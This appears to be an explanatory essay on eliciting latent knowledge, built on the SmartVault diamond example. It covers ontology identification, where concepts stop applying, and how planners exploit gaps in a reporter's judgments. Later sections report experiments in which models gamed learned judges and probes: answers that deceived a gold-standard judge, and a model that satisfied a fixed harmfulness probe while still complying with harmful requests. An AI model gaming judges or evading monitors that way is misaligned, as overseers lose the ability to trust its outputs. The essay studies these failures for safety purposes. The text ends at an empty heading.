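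In this argument, an honest translator has a dictionary that links each human word to something in the predictor's network. It looks up the predictor's value for that thing and reports it unchanged. Training changes the dictionary until the reports match the teacher's answers. Logicians would call this searching for an interpretation that makes a given set of sentences true, and usually many interpretations do. The translator might read "diamond" as the predictor's representation of eggs if that fit the answers better.

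A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the teacher has answered 20 yes-or-no questions, and the predictor has a billion internal variables that each have a 50% chance of matching any given answer. About 950 of them (a billion divided by 2²⁰) would match all 20 answers by accident. With 100 questions, the expected number falls almost to zero, although a translator that can combine variables has far more ways to find a match.

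Adding more questions does not rule out an interpretation that follows the teacher's beliefs. Suppose a fake fools the teacher, who answers that the diamond is in the vault. A translator that takes "diamond" to mean a real diamond will contradict the teacher, but one that takes it to mean anything that looks like a diamond to the teacher will agree, however many fakes the developers add. This second translator reports the predictor's values accurately. It doesn't have to imitate the teacher's reasoning, because its meaning of "diamond" makes the teacher's answer correct.

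The forum contributor compared this with ordinary translation, where a speaker of the other language can tell a translator that they have misunderstood. The predictor gives no such feedback, so the contributor suggested training the translator on the work of interpretability researchers, who study what particular parts of a network represent. Developers could also record when each representation first formed during training and what the predictor was learning at the time. A representation that formed while the predictor was learning about gems is a better candidate for "diamond" than one that formed while it was learning about eggs. The contributor admitted that the translator would copy any systematic mistakes the researchers made, and that the researchers' methods still needed much more development.

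Natural latents could also narrow the choice, because the teacher's answers don't affect which latents are natural. This would rule out many arbitrary readings but leave both "a diamond" and "something that looks like a diamond", since each corresponds to a stable pattern in the world. To choose between these, developers need cases where the two readings give different answers and a person knows what happened, such as a fake that the developers made themselves. They can recognize such cases without a general definition of clarity, but a single perfect fake mislabeled as a diamond counts in favor of the wrong reading.

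## Whether a system can learn where a concept stops applying

A short list of plainly clear cases is enough for choosing training data, but most of the cases overseers need to ask about are not on it. Developers might hope that a reporter trained on the list could work out where each concept stops applying. In February 2022, a group of researchers argued on an alignment forum that no automatic method is likely to do this safely, in response to the Alignment Research Center's request for feedback on its report. They reasoned that such a method, if it existed, would be able to do things nobody should expect of it. They looked for a formal proof of impossibility but admitted that they had not found one.

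### What the method would have to guarantee

The argument concerns a yes-or-no question *Q*, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and uses the following terms.

- *C* is a set of cases in which *Q* has an objective answer.
- *E* is the easy set of cases that humans can label correctly, taken here as a part of *C*.
- A decision boundary *B* is the set of all cases in which a reporter answers "yes". Despite the name, it is a whole region and not just an edge.
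- A reporter is conservative if it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".
- A reporter is helpful relative to *E* if it answers "yes" in at least one case outside *E*.

The researchers deliberately left some cases out of *C*, such as a diamond ground to dust that stays in the vault, or one split in two with both halves inside. They also let developers tighten the question, for instance by asking whether it is 99 percent likely that the diamond is there. They did not try to say in general which questions have objective answers.

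Neither guarantee is much use alone, because a reporter can be conservative by always answering "no" or helpful by always answering "yes". Overseers who must decide whether to carry out a plan they don't understand want a reporter that is both, because they can trust every "yes" and will sometimes get one they could not have worked out themselves.

When the predictor runs on a case, developers record every intermediate value, such as the activity of each neuron. The predictor does useful computation, relative to *E*, if some simple function of this record is both conservative and helpful. For example, the function might answer "yes" if neurons 137 and 199 are active on average when the predictor produces its final output. The researchers needed this condition because a predictor could in theory look up its forecasts in a giant table, which would leave a reporter no useful computation to read.

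They did not define "simple". If any computable function counts as simple, it is more plausible that suitable predictors exist, but less plausible that anyone could find the right function for reading them. A strict limit on the function's size has the opposite effect.

An automated ontology identifier is a method that takes *Q*, a set of correctly labeled cases from *E* and a predictor that does useful computation, and returns a conservative and helpful reporter. The name comes from the task of finding human concepts in the predictor's ontology.

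In another of the researchers' examples, a predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, and *Q* is whether an essay is about astrology. The easy set contains essays written in a child's vocabulary. Harder essays may discuss astrology without using the word, and readers might need historical or linguistic notes to recognize the topic.

### Repeating a small improvement

If a conservative reporter answers "yes" in a case outside *E*, that answer must be correct. Developers can therefore add the case to *E* with that answer as its label, train another predictor, run the identifier again and keep all the "yes" answers from both reporters. If the second reporter is also conservative, the combined answers are too, because neither reporter answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".

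Suppose *C* contains only these ten cases.

| Case | What happens | Is the diamond in the vault? | Status at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody touches it | Yes | Easy |
| 2 | A guard moves it to another shelf | Yes | Easy |
| 3 | A thief carries it out in plain view | No | Easy |
| 4 | A guard takes it to a jeweler across the street | No | Easy |
| 5 | A machine turns it over behind a screen | Yes | Hard |
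| 6 | A machine seals it in a case that destroys it on inspection | Yes | Hard |
| 7 | Technology nobody understands protects it from a thief | Yes | Hard |
| 8 | A thief swaps it for a fake | No | Hard |
| 9 | Technology nobody understands removes it | No | Hard |
| 10 | A thief takes it through the floor and feeds the camera a false image | No | Hard |

At the start, developers ask a human about cases 1 to 4 and answer "no" for all the others. The table below shows one way the process could go.

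| Round | "Yes" answers from the new reporter | All "yes" answers so far (*B*) | Easy set (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | 1, 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | 5, 7 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 1 to 7 |

Each reporter performs poorly by itself. For example, the round 1 reporter wrongly answers "no" in case 2, which a human could have answered correctly. But together the reporters answer "yes" in all five cases where the diamond is in the vault and "no" in the other five, even though humans labeled only four cases.

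The researchers' main claim is about fixed points, which are boundaries that another round would not change. Let *E*₀ be the original easy set. Suppose that for every easy set that contains *E*₀ and is smaller than *C*, developers can find a predictor that does useful computation. Then a fixed point of the process gives the right answer in every case in *C*.

1. The process stops only when developers can't find a predictor that does useful computation relative to the current *E*.
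2. By assumption, this happens only if *E* is missing some of *E*₀ or is equal to *C*.
3. *E* starts as *E*₀ and never shrinks, so it can't be missing any of *E*₀.
4. Therefore, when the process stops, *E* is equal to *C*.

This proof has a small error, which shows up in the ten cases. Only "yes" answers enlarge *E*, so cases 8 to 10 never enter it, and the process stops with seven cases in *E* instead of ten. At that stage there are no correct "yes" answers left to find, so no conservative reporter could be helpful, and the assumption requires a predictor that can't exist. Requiring a suitable predictor only while *E* is missing a case whose true answer is "yes" fixes this. The process then stops with all such cases in *B*, and every other case gets a "no", so the conclusion still holds.

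### Whether the process would get that far

The claim does not cover whether the process ever reaches a fixed point, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not shown that it does. It must reach one if *C* is finite, because each round adds at least one case, but if *C* is infinite, the process can keep improving forever and still miss almost all of *C*.

A commenter gave an example using the Hungarian essays. Suppose the easy set contains only simple essays shorter than 100,000 characters. In each round, the new reporter deletes a space from the end of an essay and passes the result to the previous reporter. After *N* rounds, the reporters can handle an essay of 100,000 + *N* characters if it ends in enough spaces and is simple once they are removed. The reporters can handle new cases after every round, but they never learn to handle an essay over 100,000 characters that ends in a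 full stop.

The researchers agreed and suggested a stronger guarantee, that each round solves a certain percentage of the remaining cases. At 10 percent per round, fewer than 1 percent would remain after 44 rounds, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. This guarantee requires much more than a single new "yes", so it is less surprising that it would lead to a perfect reporter.

Another commenter pointed out how long the process might take. A vault with 500 actuators that are each on or off has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible settings. If half of them are safe and each round adds one, developers need about 2⁴⁹⁹ rounds, far more than the operations the universe could have performed since the big bang. The researchers conceded this but thought it beside the point, because they were asking whether information from the easy set could reach that far even in principle.

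The need for perfection is a more serious weakness. Suppose the reporter in round 1 mistakes the fake in case 8 for the diamond. Its "yes" stays in *B* permanently, because a union never loses a member. It also becomes a training label. The safety guarantee requires error-free training labels, so it doesn't cover later reporters.

Even rare errors would add up. The same commenter considered 20 actuators, which have about a million (2²⁰) possible settings. If half of these are safe and each new label has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, developers have less than one chance in 10²²² of labeling all the safe settings correctly.

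The researchers replied that no single reporter has to be perfect. Developers could train several that are each 99 percent safe and accept a "yes" only when all of them output it. To make the reporters' errors independent, developers could have each one use a different source of data, such as cameras or microphones.

A commenter then described reporters whose errors coincide. In the example, the cases are numbers from 0 to 1, and the true answer is "yes" up to 0.5. Each reporter answers "yes" for its own random selection of the numbers up to 0.5, and also for every number between 0.5 and 0.51. All of them are wrong about the same 1 percent of cases, so accepting only unanimous answers removes correct answers but none of the errors. If each selection covers half of the numbers up to 0.5, about 4 percent of a single reporter's "yes" answers are wrong, compared with about 95 percent of the "yes"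 answers that ten reporters all give. Different sensors may not prevent this, since a good enough fake could fool them all.

### Where new information could come from

Several commenters objected that the process seems to create information out of nothing. The labels in *E* imply the same things about a hard case before the first round as they do afterward, and adding the reporter's own conclusions to the data can't make the evidence stronger.

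The researchers reasonably answered that the rounds might be steps in a long calculation of what the original labels already imply, much as a proof can have many lines without adding to its axioms. They said the real issue is how much the labels imply, and they doubted that labels from a limited set of cases could settle how a concept applies in situations that humans don't yet understand.

One commenter thought the puzzle came from treating a reporter's guesses as equal in reliability to the human labels. If confidence falls as the reporter moves away from the labeled cases, the puzzle goes away. For example, if each step outward is 99 percent reliable given the step before it, a chain of 69 steps is about 50 percent reliable. A reporter that tracked this would stop answering long before covering *C*. But it would stop because it was unsure, not because it recognized that a question has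 no answer. It might be almost certain where every grain of a ground-up diamond is, even if there is no answer to whether the diamond is still there.

Another commenter suggested dropping the rounds from the argument. In this version, two situations have the same easy set, the same labels and the same everything else the identifier can use, but the right answer in some further case is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A conservative reporter must answer "no" in both. The researchers replied that this reasoning would also prove that ordinary machine learning is impossible, since labeled pictures of cats and dogs never show beyond doubt that the question is about cats and dogs. People also learn one another's concepts from a few examples and can tell when someone has understood.

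This reply doesn't save the guarantee. Ordinary machine learning is usually right but isn't guaranteed to be, and the researchers named the safety guarantee as the difference between their problem and ordinary learning. Suppose developers accept a "yes" only if every rule that fits the labels also gives "yes". One such rule is "the diamond is in the vault, and this case is one of those that humans labeled". It fits the labels perfectly and gives "no" for every case that humans didn't label, so the reporter could never give a new "yes".

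Developers have to exclude rules like this one for a reporter to learn anything, and whatever excludes them supplies part of the information that lets the reporter go beyond *E*. In the researchers' setup, much of this exclusion comes from the condition of useful computation, which assumes that the predictor already contains something close enough to the human concept for a simple function to find. When a commenter said that the mysterious information came from the assumptions, one of the researchers agreed, but said that it was hard to reject any of them without also giving up on automated ontology identification.

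### Knowing when to stop

The researchers then argued that the process would need information about what people value. People use concepts to simplify the world, and unfamiliar situations sometimes force them to revise these simplifications. There is usually more than one reasonable revision, and people choose according to their goals.

One of the researchers had seen this at a paragliding event where the organizers sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license. The organizers easily found a way to include the pilot, but they had to choose a group. They could treat the pilot as unlicensed if they cared about the law, or group the pilot with the licensed ones if they cared about safety in the air. The original distinction didn't depend on values, since each pilot either had a license or did not, but the choice of how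 to extend it did.

An automated ontology identifier must therefore either extend a concept as people would want in every case it is given, or stop when a situation becomes so strange that people would want to revise the concept. People revise their concepts mainly when these no longer serve their goals, so the system would need to understand those goals to know when to stop. Both options require information about values, but the training data contains only answers to factual questions.

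If this is right, narrow elicitation may lose one of its advantages. A reporter that only has to learn human concepts can describe what a plan would do and leave people to judge it by their own values. This doesn't work if the reporter must also learn those values to apply the concepts to new plans.

The researchers saw no reason to doubt that people could study a predictor piece by piece and find human concepts in it. They also expected that a detailed computer copy of a human brain could extend "diamond" sensibly to unfamiliar physics, because it would share human values. They doubted only that a method could do this automatically, with a safety guarantee, from a finite set of easy cases.

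### The mirror-imaged dog

A commenter suggested that the easy set might contain enough information for a system to learn where a concept stops applying. One of the researchers answered with an example in which a plan for robotic surgery would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work normally. But many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a body built from one form can't use food built from the other. The dog could not live on any food on Earth, so it would starve.

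The people training the system might never have heard of this. They would see an apparently successful operation, but their dog would die a few days later, and even an autopsy would find nothing wrong with its organs. Asking "Will the dog be able to eat food from Earth?" would have exposed the problem, but they thought only to ask "Is the dog healthy?" The researcher wanted the system not to stretch "healthy" to cover such a case.

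If the plan had mirror-imaged the diamond instead of the dog, nobody would mind, and everyone would agree that the diamond was still in the vault. A system can safely ignore a dog or a diamond moving or turning around, since people ignore this too. It can also ignore mirror-imaging for the diamond, but not for the dog. According to the researcher, mirror-imaging doesn't affect what people value in a diamond, and a system would have to know what people value in a dog to see why the dog is different. Developers could write a rule against mirror-imaging, but there would always be another example that their rules didn't cover.

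The example combines two problems that need different treatment. The first is whether the dog is healthy, which may have no settled answer. One could call it a healthy animal in a world without food for it, just as a fish on a riverbank may be in perfect condition except for where it is. The second is whether the dog will starve, which is an ordinary hidden fact. A predictor that correctly forecasts the next month of footage has to account for the starvation, and a truthful reporter could disclose it without deciding what "healthy" means, though overseers would still have to ask.

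The dog and the diamond also differ factually more than the researcher allowed. Diamond's crystal structure is the same as its mirror image, so mirror-imaging a stone changes little except the arrangement of its facets and flaws. Almost all predictions about the stone stay the same, while predictions about the dog's next month change completely. A system that used this difference could treat the two cases differently without being told anything about values.

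However, the system could not rely only on the size of the change. Moving a dog to a new home changes most of what a camera will record, but the dog may be just as healthy. The system needs some idea of which consequences are relevant to "healthy", and it can learn part of this from the easy set. If people label muddy dogs and sleeping dogs healthy but dogs that have stopped eating unhealthy, their labels show which differences they care about. Factual answers can therefore contain some information about values.

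Another commenter suggested a way to use such information. Nearly all the pilots at the paragliding event might have been either both licensed and experienced or neither. A system could detect this pattern and leave a pilot with only one of the two properties unclassified. Similarly, almost every dog in the easy set that has working organs can also live on ordinary food, and vice versa, so the system could avoid labeling the mirror-imaged dog healthy.

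The commenter recognized that this requires a sense of which properties matter. If the unlicensed, inexperienced pilots happened to be called John, Sarah and Kelly, the system should not stop just because another unlicensed pilot had a different name. The commenter hoped that some properties are more natural than others. The researcher agreed that the system should aim to detect unusual cases, but thought they would have to be unusual with respect to what people value. A system that refused all sophisticated plans would avoid the problem, but it would be less capable than the systems of less cautious developers.

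The commenter also pointed to programs that generate pictures of faces. These produce new faces and rarely anything else, so they seem both safe and able to generalize. Someone replied that making faces is different from recognizing them. A program that reliably draws faces may still give a high score to a picture that is not a face, for instance because the picture has very little random detail. Narrow elicitation needs recognition, because the reporter doesn't choose which cases it has to judge.

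### Three ways out of the dilemma

The most damaging reply is that *C* changes during the argument. At first it contains only cases where *Q* has an objective answer, which excludes the ground-up diamond. But the researchers' conclusion about values depends on cases where the meaning of *Q* is in doubt. In those cases, according to the commenter, a system could answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" only by working out what its owner really wants to know, such as whether the diamond can still be spent.

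With *C* as first defined, the result is not absurd. The process would produce a reporter that is right in every clear case, which would completely solve narrow elicitation. The researchers may doubt that anyone can build one, but that doubt is no longer about extending concepts to cases where people would have to revise them. If *C* also includes the disputed cases, the main claim assumes much more, because it requires a suitable predictor for every easy set, up to the larger *C*. The commenter thought there was already strong reason to doubt that such predictors exist.

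The researchers had anticipated part of this. They wrote that even if developers confine the system to familiar cases, a system that *would* be safe outside them still raises the question of where it learned about values. But a guarantee that covers only *C* doesn't imply that the system would be safe anywhere else. A conservative reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", so where there is no true answer, it can answer either way and still be conservative. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the ground-up diamond. That gap is a concern for overseers, but it isn't evidence that the system has learned anyone's values.

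A second commenter wanted to fill this gap by letting the reporter answer "ambiguous". The commenter treated the true answer as a partial function, as in the earlier model of questions, so a question may have no true answer when, for instance, a machine takes a diamond apart into molecules and puts it together again. A useful reporter could recognize easy cases, solve some hard cases that are still clear, and call everything else ambiguous. The commenter thought that would be enough, because people can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without being able to tell, for every arrangement of molecules, whether it is a person.

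The commenter was responding to one of the researchers, who had said that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a true boundary, the ability to generalize or the safety guarantee. The researcher argued that without a true boundary there would be no fact about the right answer, so a safety guarantee would be meaningless. But the guarantee can still mean something if a question has a right answer in millions of cases and none in a few others. Developers can still require the reporter to answer "yes" only where "yes" is right. This stricter rule forbids a "yes" for the ground-up diamond as well as for the stolen one.

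The reporter now has to avoid answering "yes" in ambiguous cases, so part of the original problem remains. But it can be conservative, as the short list of clear cases is, because calling a clear case ambiguous makes the reporter less useful without making it less safe. It still needs enough information to know that it isn't answering "yes" in ambiguous cases.

In the third reply, the commenter who had suggested that a system might know when to stop tried to explain where that information could come from. They proposed that any set of training cases has a safe closure, a larger set that definitely does not go too far. Logical consequences of the training cases would be a trivial example. If people know that the diamond was in the vault at noon and that nothing moved before one o'clock, then it was in the vault at half past twelve. The repeated process would expand to the edge of this closure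 and stop there, with many cases in *C* still unanswered.

The researchers' main claim does not rule this out, because it assumes that developers can always find another useful predictor. If at some point they couldn't, the closure would be smaller than *C*. The researchers would have found such a limit surprising. Yet a method for eliciting latent knowledge could be valuable even if it worked only once, from labels that humans had checked, and never again from labels it had produced. Another commenter similarly said that a solution doesn't need the assumption.

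It is hard to decide how much the closure should include. Logical consequences are safe but don't extend far, since no set of labels about guards and shelves logically implies anything about a machine that nobody has seen. To include case 7, developers need a further assumption, such as that the way the diamond is protected makes no difference to whether it is in the vault. That assumption is true, and people who understand the concept would accept it at once. But "a change that leaves every organ working makes no difference to health" sounds just as safe to anyone who doesn't know about mirror-image molecules. The dog therefore remains a good objection to any closure built from assumptions that merely seem harmless.

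The argument supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. Labels from the easy set can't by themselves guarantee that a reporter will stop in time, so developers who want that guarantee need another source for it, such as the predictor's own concepts or their own knowledge of which changes matter. The argument does not show that a reporter must know everything people value before it can stop, or that stopping early would make it useless.

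### Going on where narrow elicitation stops

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when concepts that made sense in one model of the world break down in another. The mirror-imaged dog is an example. "Healthy" worked well as long as dogs with normal organs could eat normal food, but it splinters into at least two concepts when they can't.

In narrow elicitation, the reporter would decline to answer at this point, or answer more definite questions about organs and food. Concept extrapolation, the aim of the LessWrong collection mentioned earlier, instead tries to extend the concept safely. For the dog, that means choosing between possible ways to extend "healthy". An owner who wants a living pet cares whether the dog can eat, so "healthy" should not apply. A museum that wants a perfect specimen might choose a different extension.

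Concept extrapolation therefore assumes that people's goals help determine how a concept should grow, which the 2022 argument presents as a difficulty. It needs information about those goals and can't avoid questions about values. It also has to meet a higher standard, because wrongly extending "healthy" gives the owner an answer that will kill the dog, whereas wrongly stopping leaves the owner without an answer. But it might work in a future so strange that very few questions still have settled answers. A reporter limited to clear cases could answer little there, however well it had learned when to stop.

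## What happens when a planner searches for gaps in the boundary

A reporter might place the boundary correctly in almost every case that developers test and still be unsafe to plan with. Developers test cases that they thought of or drew at random, but the SmartVault's search procedure compares many plans and keeps those that get good answers. The search therefore keeps bad plans that the reporter wrongly approves and discards the other bad plans.

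*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the same effect in language models. A mistake that is rare in a model's ordinary output can become common once someone keeps only the outputs that a scorer rates highly, even if nothing in the process represents the scorer's weakness. In one case, a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, which raised the share of a model's explanations that passed the automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model became no more precise at its real task of finding defects.

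If a scorer overrates every output by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the same plan wins, although a fixed cutoff would let more bad plans through. Wahi also shows that distance from ordinary cases doesn't by itself determine how vulnerable a scorer is. The scorer may be accurate on a very unusual plan and wrong about a slightly unusual one. Overseers who reject everything strange therefore still need the boundary to be accurate near ordinary cases.

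### Assuming competence until something breaks

Selection by the planner is one reason to take seriously Charlie Steiner's objection to assuming that humans judge everything competently until something goes wrong. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, he compared this to treating the real world as a "perturbative approximation" to an ideal one. Physicists use perturbation to solve a problem by starting from the exact solution to a similar one and adding corrections, which works as long as the corrections are small. "The same diamond" is close to an ideal concept in a vault where little happens to diamonds. But a planner rewarded for keeping "the same diamond" in place may find the situations where the corrections are large.

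People normally assume they can judge a situation competently until something breaks. This serves them well because nobody is searching for situations where their words don't clearly apply, and because they usually notice the break. Overseers of the vault may not notice, since a plan that exploits the reporter's mistake produces good footage and a reassuring answer. They are safer if, before anyone relies on the answer, someone has to show that the case is one that humans judge well.

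### Three ways to exploit the boundary

A planner can find a borderline case that the reporter classifies as a clear one. Suppose a plan grinds the diamond to dust and mixes it into the vault's concrete floor. No thief could carry it off, so if the reporter's output is that the diamond is in the vault, this plan may rank above every plan that keeps the stone whole. A search favors borderline cases because they drop some of the requirements that made the task hard.

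The answer can also be true but miss what the asker cared about. If the plan leaves the diamond intact and fills the rest of the vault with concrete, "yes" is correct, but the owner will never wear the diamond again. The same problem arises with the mirror-imaged dog if its owner asks only about its organs. The LessWrong page *conservative concept* describes an AI that has to make a burrito. A poisoned burrito is still a burrito, and showing the AI one poisoned example may teach it to avoid only that poison.

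Finally, a plan can make a large change through small steps that each look like a clear case. If overseers ask every day whether the diamond is where it was yesterday, to the nearest millimeter, a machine can move it out of the vault over several years without ever getting a "no". The overseers can prevent this by comparing the diamond's position each day with its position on the first day.

That remedy is less useful when people want some change. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person could use narrow answers to choose whom to trust with later decisions, usually a version of themselves from the near future. That person would choose the next one, and the chain would continue until it reached someone wise enough to judge the AI's long-term plans. They acknowledge that small errors at each step could make the process go badly wrong. Suppose each daily handover has a 1 in 1,000 chance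 of a lasting error. The chance of avoiding one for ten years is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6 percent.

Christiano and colleagues think this risk is essentially inevitable, because people already make daily choices that shape who they will be tomorrow. But selection can make the drift worse. A chain of 3,650 equal steps in random directions along a line typically ends about 60 steps from its start, since √3650 ≈ 60. If a planner favors steps in one direction, the chain can end 3,650 steps away. Comparing each person in the chain with the first would catch the drift, but it would also count growing wiser as a fault.

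### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the reporter wrongly passes 1 bad plan in 10,000 as clearly safe, and the search tries 100,000 bad plans. The expected number of false passes is

100,000 × 0.0001 = 10.

If the plans pass or fail independently, at least one false pass is almost certain, because the chance of none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 percent.

Independence means that learning the verdict on one bad plan gives no information about the verdict on another. Real plans are often variations on the same idea, so their verdicts tend to match. The expected number of false passes is ten in every row below, but the chance of at least one varies widely.

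| How the verdicts on 100,000 bad plans are related | Expected false passes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 groups of 100 plans that pass or fail together | 10 | 9.5% |
| All pass or fail together | 10 | 0.01% |

In the middle row, the search usually finds no gap, but when it finds one, at least 100 plans get through it. Correlation among plans gives some protection against a short search, but less against a long one, which can try more distinct ideas rather than more variations on the same ones.

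These figures also depend on the search drawing plans at random. Suppose a plan fools the reporter only when 20 on/off settings all have particular values. A random plan has about a one-in-a-million chance of this (1 in 2²⁰). But if the reporter gives a probability that rises slightly with each correct setting, the search can flip the settings one at a time, keep every change that raises the probability, and reach the gap in about 20 trials. A reporter that answers only "yes" or "no" gives the search much less information about which changes help.

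A false pass does harm only if the planner chooses it. Suppose ten bad plans pass and the planner picks at random among those that pass. If 1,000 good plans also pass, the chance of a bad choice is 10 in 1,010, or about 1 percent. If only ten good plans pass, the chance is one half. One commenter on the announcement argued that good plans are likely to become scarce as tasks get more ambitious, because it gets harder to bring about a state that really is good, while tampering with the sensors stays about as hard as before.

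### Optimization against learned judges and probes

Goodhart's law, the idea that optimizing an imperfect measure can hurt, is much older than language models. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the version in which true performance declines once optimization passes a critical point. In several recent experiments with language models as judges, true performance barely improved to begin with.

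The nearest thing to a planner is a system that generates several candidates and returns the one a judge rates highest. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them without seeing the tests. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent. Sixteen candidates were enough to widen the gap this much because the judge accepted about 45 percent of wrong programs, a far higher error rate than the reporter's in the arithmetic above.

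Zhou also trained a model on school math problems using the model's own judgments as the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. The pass rate did not become inflated when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead. Accuracy was low because the answer format suppressed the model's reasoning. When models could reason first, they started with 76 to 88 percent accuracy, and their pass rates ended about 9 to 13 percentage points above their accuracy. This fits the point about scarce good plans, since a judge has fewer wrong answers to accept when accuracy is high. With a different model family, the inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

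Better judges take longer to hack. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school math in 12 pairings with various judges, none of which saw the correct answers. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 0.04. The table gives results for the smaller model with three judges from one family, before training and after 150 steps.

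| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Wang repeated the training but rewarded correct answers, and the smaller model's accuracy after 150 steps was 32 percent. The judges therefore probably caused the declines in the first two rows, but not the lack of improvement in the third. The larger model gained about 5 percentage points from the true reward. One answer that fooled the strongest judge had every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

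Testing a judge on a fixed set of cases can mislead developers about how well it will hold up when models are trained against it, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a strong model as the "gold standard", trained smaller judges to agree with it, and then trained other models to score well with those judges. Judges that reasoned before scoring were not much better than non-reasoning judges on fixed examples, but the difference was large in training. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges got higher and higher scores from them but lower scores from the gold standard. Models trained with the reasoning judges also got very high scores from the gold standard, but partly by producing outputs that deceived it, so it could no longer serve as a check. The same outputs deceived a different judge on a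 public benchmark.

Monitors that read a model's activations have a mixed record. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a model to satisfy a probe for harmfulness. When the probe was fixed, the model could satisfy it completely and still comply with harmful requests. Repeatedly refitting the probe during training made the model safer and more honest, and new probes could still detect the problem behavior. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that whether the original probe still works after training depends on the training method, but that probes trained afterward consistently detected toxicity well.

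This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can escape one probe without erasing what the probe was measuring. But refitting a probe requires labeled examples. Toxicity is easy to recognize, so researchers can keep labeling a model's outputs as they change, but the vault's overseers can't label the plans that matter most because the footage is misleading.

These experiments studied wrong answers that pass as right, mostly on tasks with definite answers. They don't directly measure how often a search finds an ambiguous case that a judge passes as clear. Judges of ambiguity are probably no more robust, because people disagree more about which cases are ambiguous than about arithmetic, and developers would have fewer reliable labels to train the judges on.

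### Acting only on an unambiguous "yes"

Overseers could adopt a one-sided rule and carry out a plan only if the reporter answers with an unambiguous "yes", treating "ambiguous" as "no". They would then never need to settle the right answer in a borderline case. For example, they would reject a plan that leaves diamond dust in the floor if the reporter recognizes the case as borderline, regardless of whether anyone thinks the dust counts as the diamond.

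One argument for the rule comes from Christiano and colleagues, who think that something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive and well. If that is true, people already have good reason to refuse any plan that leads to an unclear answer, and they lose little by refusing it. The argument is most convincing about whether people are alive. Even there, surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the heart and circulation for a while, and somebody could call that patient's status unclear even though the operation is going well. The argument is weaker about whether people are happy, which Christiano and colleagues include in the same list, because plenty of people with good lives would struggle to say whether they are happy.

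#### Refusing harmless plans

The rule will also refuse plans that would have turned out well. *Conservative concept* describes a way to limit this. Suppose someone confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept they have in mind. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also covers 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" covers far less but still allows new examples. A planner using narrow concepts like this would make a burrito from shop ingredients rather than with molecular machinery. If an unusual step had large advantages, the planner could flag it for the user to check. This works when the user can understand the step, but the user often won't understand the steps that the vault's AI proposes.

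Refusals can make the chosen plan more dangerous. In the earlier example, 1,000 good plans and ten bad ones passed, so a random choice among them was bad about 1 percent of the time. If a stricter reporter calls 99 percent of the good plans ambiguous but still passes the same ten bad ones, ten of each remain, and a random choice is bad half the time. Stricter standards help only if they remove a larger share of the bad plans that were passing than of the good ones.

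Refusing every plan can also lead to a bad outcome. If a thief is on the way and the vault does nothing, the diamond is stolen. The one-sided rule therefore needs a reasonably safe fallback, and overseers can't assume that inaction is one.

#### Pressure on the judge of ambiguity

The rule requires a judgment about which answers are unambiguous, and the search will favor plans for which that judgment is wrong. *conservative concept* likewise argues that if safety depends on a restriction to conservative plans, strong optimization will favor plans that exploit loopholes in what counts as "conservative".

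Suppose developers add a separate judge of ambiguity that misses 1 in 100 of the bad plans the reporter passes. If its mistakes are independent of the reporter's, the expected number of false passes falls from 10 to 0.1, and the chance of at least one falls to about 10 percent. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Zhou's programming experiment, three judges all accepted the same wrong program 2.38 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When one judge passes a bad plan, the others are more likely to pass it too, so correlation among judges raises the chance of a false pass, whereas correlation among plans lowered it.

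Optimization can also strengthen this correlation. Zhou trained a model to satisfy three judges from different families at once. The share of its wrong math answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, and the share accepted by a larger judge not used in training rose from 56 to 85 percent.

Making the judge write down its own answer before considering the model's did help. On the math problems, which the judge could solve by itself about 93 percent of the time, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. On the programming problems, the same procedure made the weakest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Human overseers of the vault are more like the weakest judge, since they can't work out for themselves where a complicated plan will leave the diamond.

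Developers could also keep one check out of the search, as Zhou did with the hidden test answers. Overseers would apply it only to the planner's final plan. The check loses its value if they respond to each rejection by asking for another plan, because the search then includes the check. If it misses 1 bad plan in 100 and the planner keeps proposing bad ones, overseers should expect to approve one after about 100 attempts. A rejection is therefore a reason to find out what is wrong with the planner before running it again.

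#### Harms that no question covers

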